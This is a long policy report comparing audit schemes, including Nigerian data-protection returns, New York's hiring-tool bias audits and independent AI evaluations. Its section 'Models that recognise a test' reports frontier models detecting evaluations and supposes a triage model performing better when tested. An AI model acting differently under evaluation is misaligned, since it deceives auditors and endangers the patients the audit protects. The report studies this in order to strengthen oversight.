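The commission's compliance revenue grew 53-fold between 2022 and 2025. Vanguard puts the commission's total income at ₦7.2 billion and attributes it to registrations, compliance revenue and fines. Filing fees cannot explain all of the 2025 compliance revenue, because even if all 3,327 organisations had paid the top fee of ₦1 million, the total would have been ₦3.3 billion, about two-thirds of that revenue.

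The scheme appeals to a government short of money mainly because the organisations that handle the data pay for the audits and much of the oversight. The fees also give the commission a reason to pursue organisations that don't file, as it did in 2025.

The filing fees give the commission no reason to look closely at the returns it receives. A false return brings in the same fee as a true one, and rejecting it means extra work and perhaps a dispute with a bank. If Nigeria judges the commission by its revenue, the commission will tend to focus on collecting more returns. Vanguard's report praises it on that basis, for putting billions into "the country's coffers".

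The same money could pay for back-checks. Repeating 20 per cent of the latest returns, the same share as in Gujarat's experiment, would mean about 665 audits. At ₦2.5 million each, again an invented price, they would cost ₦1.7 billion, or a third of the commission's compliance revenue for 2025. Repeating 3 per cent would cost about ₦250 million and would be enough to show roughly how often returns are false.

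### Paperwork and protection

The commission has some tools for checking its auditors. It lists monitoring licensed firms as one of its nine main processes, and it can demand more information after receiving a return. But NDPC's annual report describes no repeat audits and doesn't say how many returns officials found to be wrong. The report's tally of the year's activities includes 54 courtesy visits, 86 stakeholder engagements and 201 social media posts. The commission did survey licensed firms, but mostly about their training, their templates and their clients' difficulties. The percentages in one of the survey's tables appear to be based on answers from only 26 firms.

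The commission also tends to reward attendance at training. It scores data protection officers out of 100, with 40 marks for taking part in four approved programmes a year and 15 for a course of at least 40 hours. Only 20 marks require an examination, so an officer could score 80 without one. A proficiency test for data auditors, like APTECA's for maize analysts, could use a practice database with planted faults.

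The scheme's defenders can point to its rapid growth. Nigeria had hundreds of licensed firms and 7,000 verified officers within about six years of the first regulation. The commission also credits the sector with 41,425 jobs, but does not explain how it counted them. An organisation that has to name an officer, list its contractors and count its breaches may well discover problems it had never looked for, even if its auditor is lenient.

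However, none of the commission's figures measures whether people's data is safer, and some of its observations are worrying. Its report describes what looks like a trend of financial institutions opening accounts without customers' consent. It also says many organisations let software make important decisions without the human review the law requires, a practice it calls "quite notorious in credit scoring". Yet finance files more audit returns than any other sector. The offenders could all be institutions that never filed, or their auditors could have missed or ignored the problem.

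The commission could test whether the audits work, because it holds both the complaints and the audit returns. If lenders that filed clean returns attract as many upheld complaints as lenders that filed none, the audits are probably having little effect. The comparison would need to account for lender size, since large lenders file more often and have more customers who might complain.

An even cheaper check needs only a web browser. The commission has noticed that organisations often copy one another's privacy notices, and it calls these notices the "first and easiest way" to spot an organisation that breaks the rules. Its directive also requires websites to show a cookie notice prominently, and not at the bottom of the page. A junior official could compare a hundred websites with their returns in a week or so. This would not reveal a clerk selling patients' records, but it would expose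 firms that had filled in their returns without checking their websites. The directive treats a filed return only as initial evidence of good faith, so an organisation must still answer a complaint with real proof.

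## AI hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to examine the decisions of software that employers use to screen job applicants. Nigeria's data auditors, by contrast, file a return that doesn't cover how often automated decisions are wrong. The New York law, in force since July 2023, was one of the first anywhere to require independent audits of commercial AI systems and to make the results public. New York is far richer than Nigeria or Bangladesh, but the department that enforces the law had no AI specialists and got no extra money for the work.

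### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, rank or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

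The fine is up to US$500 for a first violation and US$500 to 1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a new violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. The rules exclude auditors who helped to build, sell or use the tool, and those who work for the employer or the developer or have a financial stake in either. The client still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

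Early drafts of the law put the audit duty on developers. It moved to employers after heavy lobbying, according to *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The city would have struggled to regulate developers anyway, because many are based elsewhere. Countries that import AI systems have the same difficulty.

### The impact ratio

The law's main measure compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

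impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In an invented example, 200 men and 200 women apply for a job.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 48 | 24% | 0.80 |

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The women's ratio here is exactly 0.8. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, it would have been 0.78.

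Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, because a tool can treat women and Black applicants fairly on average but still be unfair to Black women. The department's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.98 by sex and 0.84 by race, but the 17 Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so an auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the example.

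Some tools score every candidate and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.43.

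### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Groves could identify only about 20 employers in the city with a published audit as of March 2024. Comparing that figure with the city's roughly 200,000 employers is not very informative, because most of them are surely small and many may not use AI hiring software.

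New York City keeps no central collection of the audits, and employers post them wherever they like. Gerchick and five other researchers, some of them at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, spent hundreds of hours searching for them. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An industry survey had found that over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software makes the kind of decision the law covers.

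These figures don't show what share of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a tool. It might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or it might have had an audit done and kept it private, as auditors told Groves some clients did. *Null Compliance* is named after this problem of not being able to tell from a missing report whether an employer has broken the law.

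### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

An employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight in choosing candidates, a manager's reading of the CV 35 per cent and a written test 25 per cent, because the tool's score has the largest weight. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 35 per cent and raises the manager's to 40, it doesn't need an audit, although the software is the same and most of the same people may be rejected. Outsiders can't see the weights. One person told Groves that the definition of which tools need an audit created "huge loopholes", because an employer can always point to a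 human who clicks something at the end.

An employer also has good reasons to decide that it isn't covered. The largest possible fine is US$547,500 a year. If the chance of paying it were one in 100, the expected cost would be about US$5,500, less than an audit might cost. Publishing audit results can also be riskier than not publishing them, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate sue under federal discrimination law. One of Groves's interviewees, who had worked for a developer, said "everybody is scared" of publishing such a figure. Some auditors said their clients were waiting to see whether the city would fine anyone.

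Nigeria's data protection commission could at least check its register for missing returns, but New York has neither a register of employers that use hiring tools nor an official file of audits.

### Auditors work with what they are given

The calculation is simple, but the data it needs are hard to get. Many employers never ask applicants about race or sex. Some told auditors that they could not be biased because they did not collect this information, but a tool can discriminate against applicants even if nobody records their race. Auditors told Groves that some in the trade guessed race and sex from names, which the law does not allow. At one client with no records, someone assumed that half the applicants were men and half were women.

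When an employer lacks data, the developer often has data pooled from many customers. The rules allow audits to use it, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data. One former auditor recalled having to be "kind of aggressive" with a developer to get the right figures. An auditor that depends on the audited party for every number can calculate correctly and still report a ratio that does not describe the employer's hiring.

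The rules also allow invented test data if there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor had given made-up applicants random scores. Random scores should be about equal across groups, so such an audit will usually produce good ratios however the tool treats real people.

Of the 116 audits, 83 per cent lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the earlier example, suppose 50 more people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 48 of 250 women, or 19.2 per cent, and their ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the rate is 39.2 per cent and the ratio rises to 1.31. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same kind of range for the published audits. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have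 been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, because it puts every unidentified applicant in one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the share fell to 28 per cent.

### A poor ratio breaks no rule

An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the figure. The city expected publicity to lead candidates to avoid biased tools and employers to replace those tools. But candidates can avoid a tool only if they find the audit, understand its table of ratios, and have another job to apply for. Federal discrimination law still applies, but a different body enforces it.

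Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study, *Null Compliance*, counted individual ratios, and 4 per cent of its 386 were below 0.8. Both figures can be true because the 386 ratios came from only 13 distinct reports, so about 15 were low, or slightly more than one per report on average.

Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One developer wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", but did not publish the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools whose audits lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

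Auditors praised the law for giving them a standard test, which most AI audits lack, and some said it had led clients to adopt better data practices. Someone who helped employers prepare for audits described the law as an awful first attempt that would make later ones better.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

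The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department has not agreed that all 17 were violations. Even so, the gap between one and 17 is too large to be explained by differences of judgement.

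The 32 employers were also easier to check than most. The department had taken their names from publications by the ACLU and Cornell University, so all of them had published something. Neither review provided evidence about employers that had posted no audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two during the review period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. State auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a helpline that passed on every call would have received few complaints, because candidates who get no notice cannot know that software rejected their applications.

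The state's auditors concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative and rarely used it. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no such power, but the law's text seems to support the auditors. It lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations and does not require a complaint first.

### The city's answer

Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the department, told the City Council six months before the review appeared that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first".

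The department accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, to ask the city's technology office for help in reviewing audits and to have employers demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because a department that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them.

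Since then, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, is a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. It also mentions a new research and analytics division. In a speech this autumn, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

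New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* requires a study of how these tools affect employees. In May a council bill proposed an AI office with an online complaint portal. The portal would solve the problem of lost phone calls, but candidates would not learn from it that a tool had screened them. Neither the law nor the bill changes who decides whether a tool is covered.

### With fewer staff than New York

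Lack of staff explains only part of New York's problems. The department had a written procedure for these investigations and could consult technical experts elsewhere in the city government, but it used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies. State auditors found the potential violations largely by reading published reports carefully. A small regulator with a good checklist and one or two competent reviewers could do the same.

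A poorer country may have fewer outsiders to do the work they did in New York. Students and civil rights researchers found the audits, and state officials checked the city's work, and the department paid for none of it. Without them, the public would have known little beyond the one problem the department found among 32 companies. A country with few such groups would need a law requiring every audit to be filed in one place, so that a single official could at least count them.

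New York's published audits suggest that auditors will report unwelcome numbers when those numbers have few consequences. In Gujarat, where a bad reading could lead to closure, auditors failed to report most breaches of the soot limit. New York's record cannot show how honest its auditors were, because neither the researchers nor the state reran an audit on the original hiring data. It also cannot show whether hiring became fairer.

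Going further than New York's law and banning any tool with a ratio below 0.8 would give the ratio legal consequences, but it would also give developers more reason to seek a false pass. A developer whose tool scored 0.76 would lose every sale in the country, and its auditor could probably raise the score above 0.8 by pooling different customers' data or leaving out a small group. Published ratios might then cluster just above 0.8, much as Gujarat's soot readings clustered just under the limit.

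## AI assessments that governments can draw on today

New York's auditors had to rely on the data that employers and developers gave them. A health ministry in Accra or Dhaka is in a weaker position, because the company that built its software is often abroad. It can still draw on tests of AI systems by independent evaluators, government institutes and commercial firms, and laws in Illinois and the European Union will produce more assessments from late 2027. Little of this work covers how a system performs in a clinic in a poorer country.

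### The model, the system and the company

Suppose the triage software from the first section runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A large foreign company built the model. A smaller developer rents it, writes instructions for it, adds a form for the nurse and sells the result to the ministry. An assessor can test the model on its own, test the finished system in the clinics, or examine how the two companies work.

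To test a general model, assessors mostly use benchmarks (large sets of questions with known answers) and red teaming, in which people try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. They can test a closed model from anywhere through API access, an account that lets their software send the model questions. Testing can be expensive. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a Stanford University project called HELM that tested 30 models on 42 scenarios. Using the closed models cost US$38,001, and the open ones needed about 19,500 hours on GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI, which is more than three months on eight GPUs running day and night.

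Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer. Only the developer can give an assessor access to a closed model's internals, its training records or the staff who built it.

Dias notes that the most common tests are of general models, and that these miss risks from a developer's instructions, filters, interfaces and later training. For example, if a developer told a good model to keep urgent cases below a fifth of the total in a triage system, it would send sick children home on a busy day, and no test of the general model would reveal this.

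To test the finished system, an assessor needs a working copy and past cases with recorded outcomes. The ministry's own clinics hold these cases, which the foreign developer lacks. Computing would also cost little, since a test on two thousand patients needs two thousand queries, or a few times that if the assessor repeats each case, whereas HELM used more than 17 million. Most of the money would go on the data scientist and the clinician. Someone should also watch the nurses at work, since software that is right 94 per cent of the time does little good if they ignore it.

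An audit of a company's procedures depends on documents and interviews. The auditor asks who approves software changes, what happens after a complaint and whether anyone keeps logs. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) found in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often see documentation as optional and time-consuming, especially records of where their data came from. An auditor with full access may therefore find few documents to review.

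| Object of the assessment | Access the assessor needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| General model | API account or downloaded weights; for deeper checks, model internals and training records | The model's developer, usually abroad |
| System in its local setting | Working copy of the software, local records with outcomes, entry to the clinics | The ministry, except for the software itself |
| Organisation's procedures | Risk assessments, change logs, incident records, staff interviews | Each company, and the ministry for its own conduct |

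Laws can block access to data even when everyone is willing to share it. According to Dias, American privacy law forbids companies to give personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless a treaty or special agreement allows it. Developing countries also have restrictive rules. AICE Africa, an AI research organisation in Kenya, tested AI safety with costly methods that keep data on local devices, because Kenya's data protection law and neighbouring countries' rules on keeping data within their borders left no simpler option. Dias argues that anonymising the data would have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost. AICE staff contributed to the brief, so this is probably their own account, but it is believable. A ministry testing its own triage system on its own patients would avoid most of these cross-border problems.

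### Independent evaluators

METR, an American non-profit, tests whether the most capable models can do long and difficult technical work. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. METR gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR could not establish the upper limit of the model's abilities with these tasks, and said it would need more hard ones to do so.

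The conditions METR works under matter as much as its results. For the next version, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement, with API access and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Working without a fee removes the auditor's most obvious reason to be lenient, but an evaluator that wants to see the next model before release must still stay on good terms with the developer. METR published these conditions, so readers can take them into account.

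Ministries can read METR's reports for free, but the reports will seldom settle whether to buy an AI product. METR examined whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. That question matters to the world, but the answer would give a clinic in Kumasi almost no help in judging whether the model can help treat sick infants.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI can test some models before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes the methods the institute used to test whether four frontier models, including one pre-release version, behave as their developers intend.

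Other governments can use some of this work directly. The institute's testing toolkit, Inspect, is free, and in June 2026 AISI announced that it was releasing more of the software behind its evaluations. In May 2026 it had agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute. Governments would still need staff to run the software, and the toolkit, which was written for frontier models, doesn't include local data such as Ghanaian patient records.

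Some developing countries have their own institutes, with much smaller budgets. Dias puts initial allocations for AI trust and safety at about US$2 million in India and US$7 million in Brazil, compared with US$65 million in 2025 for the UK's institute. Kenya is the only developing country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Through its membership, Kenya joined Singapore, Japan, the UK and others in 2025 in testing models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The tests showed that models' safeguards were weaker in languages other than English, and that machine translation was not good enough to produce the test material. Few ministries could have discovered this alone, and the findings apply to any government planning a chatbot for people who don't speak English.

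### Commercial firms and certificates

Testing firms will work for whoever pays them. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using AI, from ten industries, with 16 testing firms from nine places. One pair was Asenion, an assessor based in Canada and Sweden, and Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company that sells recruitment software in South-East Asia. They had to adapt international testing standards to local requirements. An assessor can therefore come from abroad as long as the organisation using the system gives it access. The pilot also showed how much the standard depends on what the system is used for. For example, an error rate that is tolerable in a customer service chatbot may be unacceptable in a clinic.

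Without a law or a foreign customer, few companies in developing countries pay for such tests. One of the 20 practitioners Dias interviewed said that the companies that do pay mostly had international clients and were responding to rules in richer countries, such as the EU's AI Act. Private food certificates follow the same pattern.

Accounting and inspection companies are another source of auditors. Firms such as SGS and TÜV Rheinland's Indian affiliate already visit factories in India to check them against a standard, and auditing a company's AI procedures is similar work. But a firm would need to hire statisticians and clinicians to test whether software misses sick infants.

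The procedures usually come from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI. A certificate under it shows that a company has policies and that an auditor thought the company followed them, but not that any particular product works. APTECA's label on Kenyan flour had the same limit. Dias nevertheless recommends audits of organisations as "low-hanging fruit" for countries with little money. This is reasonable, because a ministry choosing between two developers learns something if only one of them keeps a log of changes. But the certificate is not a substitute for the test on two thousand patients.

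Local certifiers are not ready to issue many of these certificates. Dias reports that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the funds and staff to take on AI, and that those involved don't yet fully understand the standard. Strict professional requirements could also exclude local assessors, who often lack internationally recognised credentials.

### What it took to test for caste

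Tests written in English for Western users need more than translation for use elsewhere. The BBQ benchmark checks whether a language model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions. It covers age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation, but not caste, so a model could do well on it and still be biased against Dalits, whom the caste system puts at the bottom.

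Dias describes how Indian researchers adapted it. They went through the question templates by hand and removed, changed or added some. People then checked that each template made sense in India. The researchers translated the templates into seven Indian languages by machine, and human translators checked the results. They then had to devise new scoring measures before they could run the test, in which another language model judged the answers.

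In a separate project, the civil society group Tattle Civic Tech brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and members of affected communities, who wrote about a thousand prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. India has 22 official languages, so covering these two kinds of harm in all of them at the same scale would take more than 20,000 prompts.

Governments can share this kind of work. Once somebody has built a good Kiswahili test, Kenya and Tanzania can both use it. But if anyone can download the test, developers can train on it.

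The 20 interviewees worked in East and South-East Asia, Latin America and Africa, for civil society groups, assurance firms and universities. Many named the lack of computing power as a major obstacle, though they would benefit from more spending on their field. Three-quarters of the world's GPU clusters are in the United States, and renting GPUs from Google costs between about US$500 and US$64,000 a month. The lack of computing power matters much more for testing large general models than for testing a system on local cases. The shortage of people affects both kinds of testing, and training in statistics, machine learning and law is expensive.

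### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois has the first American state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but theirs don't require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

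From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers with revenue above US$500 million in the previous year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, and must judge whether the developer substantially complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the state.

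Any ministry could then read an independent report on the company behind its language model without paying for it. But the developer still hires the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform. The penalties are also light. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximums of US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can pursue them. For the smallest company covered, US$1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law concerns the safety of the most advanced models, so a report on a model could be accurate and favourable even if a triage system built on it failed half its patients.

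The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what a ministry needs because it covers particular uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking and remote biometric identification among the high-risk uses. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, developers, including those based elsewhere, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

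European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, reports that an amendment adopted in May moved the start of the rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how a developer should manage quality. Europe, too, has a standard for procedures but none yet for accuracy or bias.

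Only some European conformity assessments are third-party audits. In certain cases, such as biometric systems, an independent organisation called a notified body does the assessment, as Verma and colleagues explain. In others, the developer may assess itself. The product carries the CE mark either way, so an official abroad could easily mistake the mark for an outside auditor's approval. A ministry that sees the mark should ask who did the assessment and which patients it covered.

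### Laws in developing countries

Most developing countries have no AI law that requires assessments, according to Dias. When she wrote, Brazil's legislature had a bill before it that would require risk and impact assessments for different categories of AI and let regulators decide which professional assessors to accredit. Bangladesh's impact assessments for high-risk systems were also still a policy proposal as of April 2026.

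Existing law can cover AI without a new act. Nigeria's data protection directive, for example, does so through its impact assessments. Kenya's data protection law also applies to AI, and AICE Africa's experience shows that it can hinder assessors as well as developers.

Governments also worry about retaliation. The EU's rules for foreign AI companies drew threats of tariffs, and Dias argues that poorer countries with less economic weight, especially those that depend on aid, could not withstand such pressure. That may be why setting conditions in a purchase contract looks easier than passing a law. A company that dislikes the contract can decline to bid, and no foreign government needs to be involved.

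### Audits that go out of date

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A report on the triage system would name the model version, the developer's instructions and the kind of patients in the test, and would lapse if the developer switched to a newer model.

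Even the best evaluators can end up reporting on an earlier version of a model than the one on sale. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that another METR report calls "Model 3 Early". METR disclosed this, but a less careful auditor might not, and readers would then assume that the report described the product on sale.

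An advantage of open-weight models is that the ministry can run its system on a downloaded copy, which stays the same until someone in the ministry's own supply chain changes it. Until then, last year's test still applies to the model, although the patients may have changed. The drawback is that nobody else will fix the model's faults, and Dias points out that later training by local developers can introduce new ones.

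### Tests that developers have seen

Developers can prepare for a test if they know what is in it. Suppose the triage system misses one seriously ill infant in ten. If half the test cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right, its measured miss rate will be one in twenty. The software would look safer than it is, even if the auditor were honest.

A ministry can keep the outcomes of its test cases secret, as APTECA did with the true values of its maize samples. But when the model runs on a foreign company's computers, the ministry has to send the test cases to that company, so next year's audit needs new ones. A working health service produces new cases every day.

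Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked, and to prevent companies from gaming the criteria. New York did the opposite when it fixed one published formula for everyone. A fixed formula makes reports easy to compare. A sensible compromise would be to publish the method and the pass mark but keep the test cases secret.

### Models that recognise a test

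Some models now identify some situations as possible tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise a test. A system that behaves better when it identifies a possible test will mislead the auditor without any help from the developer.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. For example, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

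Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring whether a model acts on its suspicion that it is being tested, rather than just considering the possibility. An automated judge reads signs of the model's internal state and gives a score of 6 or more out of 10 when test awareness seems to have shaped a choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of which way test awareness shifted those choices, or how far. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take a risk because it believes that nothing is real.

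The effect on an audit could be large. Suppose a model sent home 10 per cent of seriously ill infants in ordinary use but only 2 per cent when it detected signs of a test. If it detected those signs in 96 per cent of test runs, the auditor would measure a miss rate of about 2.3 per cent. Nobody has shown a triage system doing this. The institute tested for misbehaviour, and a model can spot that kind of test more easily than a routine accuracy check. Older triage software that only calculates a score can't detect tests at all.

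A ministry buying a system built on an advanced language model could take an inexpensive precaution in case the model can detect when it is being tested. The assessor can enter past cases through the same form nurses use, with the same typing errors and half-empty fields, and mix them in with the day's real patients. Better still, the ministry can record the software's decisions about real patients and compare them with what happened to those patients months later, which leaves no test for the model to detect. But any errors in the meantime could harm real patients, so this comparison cannot replace a test before purchase.

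### How much an audit report can promise

An AI system can be called "independently audited" whether the auditor spent a week with an API account or months reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. Their scheme covers frontier systems, which they define as those no more than a year behind the most advanced.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
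|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; their starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a wider look at the company's risks | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
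| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how much a reader can trust an audit's conclusion, not how safe the system is. A company could pass an AAL-1 audit and fail an AAL-2 audit of the same model because the second auditor saw documents that the first did not. METR tested Mythos 5 through an API with a little extra information, which looks like AAL-1 at most.

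The upper levels are meant to guard against deception. Gujarat's back-checkers could expose a false reading by taking their own at the same chimney. An auditor of a frontier developer would have to establish that the tested model was the one on sale, that the company had not withheld a bad result, and that it was not running a more dangerous system in-house, and nobody can yet do all of this reliably.

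Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, and would gain from a rule requiring more auditing. But they call the top two levels unattainable and are concerned about their own trade's independence, both of which count in their favour. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from an AI company, and find ways to depend less on the companies they audit.

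The levels are mainly useful to a ministry when it questions a supplier. If a developer says an outside firm has audited its model, officials can ask at what level, on which version and with what access. Even an AAL-4 audit of the company in California would not cover the two thousand patient records in the ministry's own filing cabinets.

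## What the cases have in common and how far they carry over to AI

AI auditing is too new to have much of a record, so the evidence here comes from older auditing schemes for pollution, buildings, factories, food, accounts and personal data. These schemes differ in who picks the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats the work, so comparing them gives some idea of which features matter. The table also includes Italy, which began choosing its town councils' auditors by lot in 2012 without adding back-checks, making it a useful test of random assignment alone.

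| Case | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Does anyone re-check the work? | Are reports public? | Who acts on them | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | Plant | Plant | No | No | Pollution board | 29% of readings were false passes |
| Gujarat, experiment | Lot | Central pool | Yes, 20% of readings | No | Pollution board | False passes fell by 81%, and pollution fell |
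| Gujarat since 2015 | Lot | Plant, at a fixed price | On paper only, as of 2019 | No | Pollution board | None for false passes |
| Italian town councils since 2012 | Lot | Council | National audit court monitors finances | Accounts are | Council, audit court | Studies disagree on whether surpluses rose or fell |
| Turkish buildings since 2019 | Ministry's queue | Owner, through a state account | No fixed share | No | Municipality, ministry | None for building quality |
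| Ordinary garment factory audits | Mostly the brand | Brand or factory | Rarely | No | Brand | 8% fewer violations reported when the factory paid |
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and unions jointly | Brands | Engineers follow up repairs | Yes | Brands | Over a thousand factories inspected |
| Kenyan flour (APTECA) | Programme | Mill, with subsidies | Yes, by a laboratory | Label only | Programme, standards bureau | Mills' tests became more accurate |
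| Private food certificates | Plant | Plant | Some surprise visits | Mostly not | Retailers | Better ratings went with better safety records in US meat plants |
| Chinese listed companies | Company | Company | Sometimes, by regulators | Yes | Investors, regulators | Strict auditors lost market share |
| Bangladeshi company accounts | Company | Company | Code proves only that an audit exists | No | Tax authority, banks | Registered audits roughly doubled |
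| Nigerian data protection | Audited organisation | Audited organisation | No repeat audits reported | No | Data commission | Returns fell by 29% in the latest cycle |
| New York hiring tools | Employer | Employer | Published reports reviewed once | Yes | City department | 18 reports found among 391 employers |

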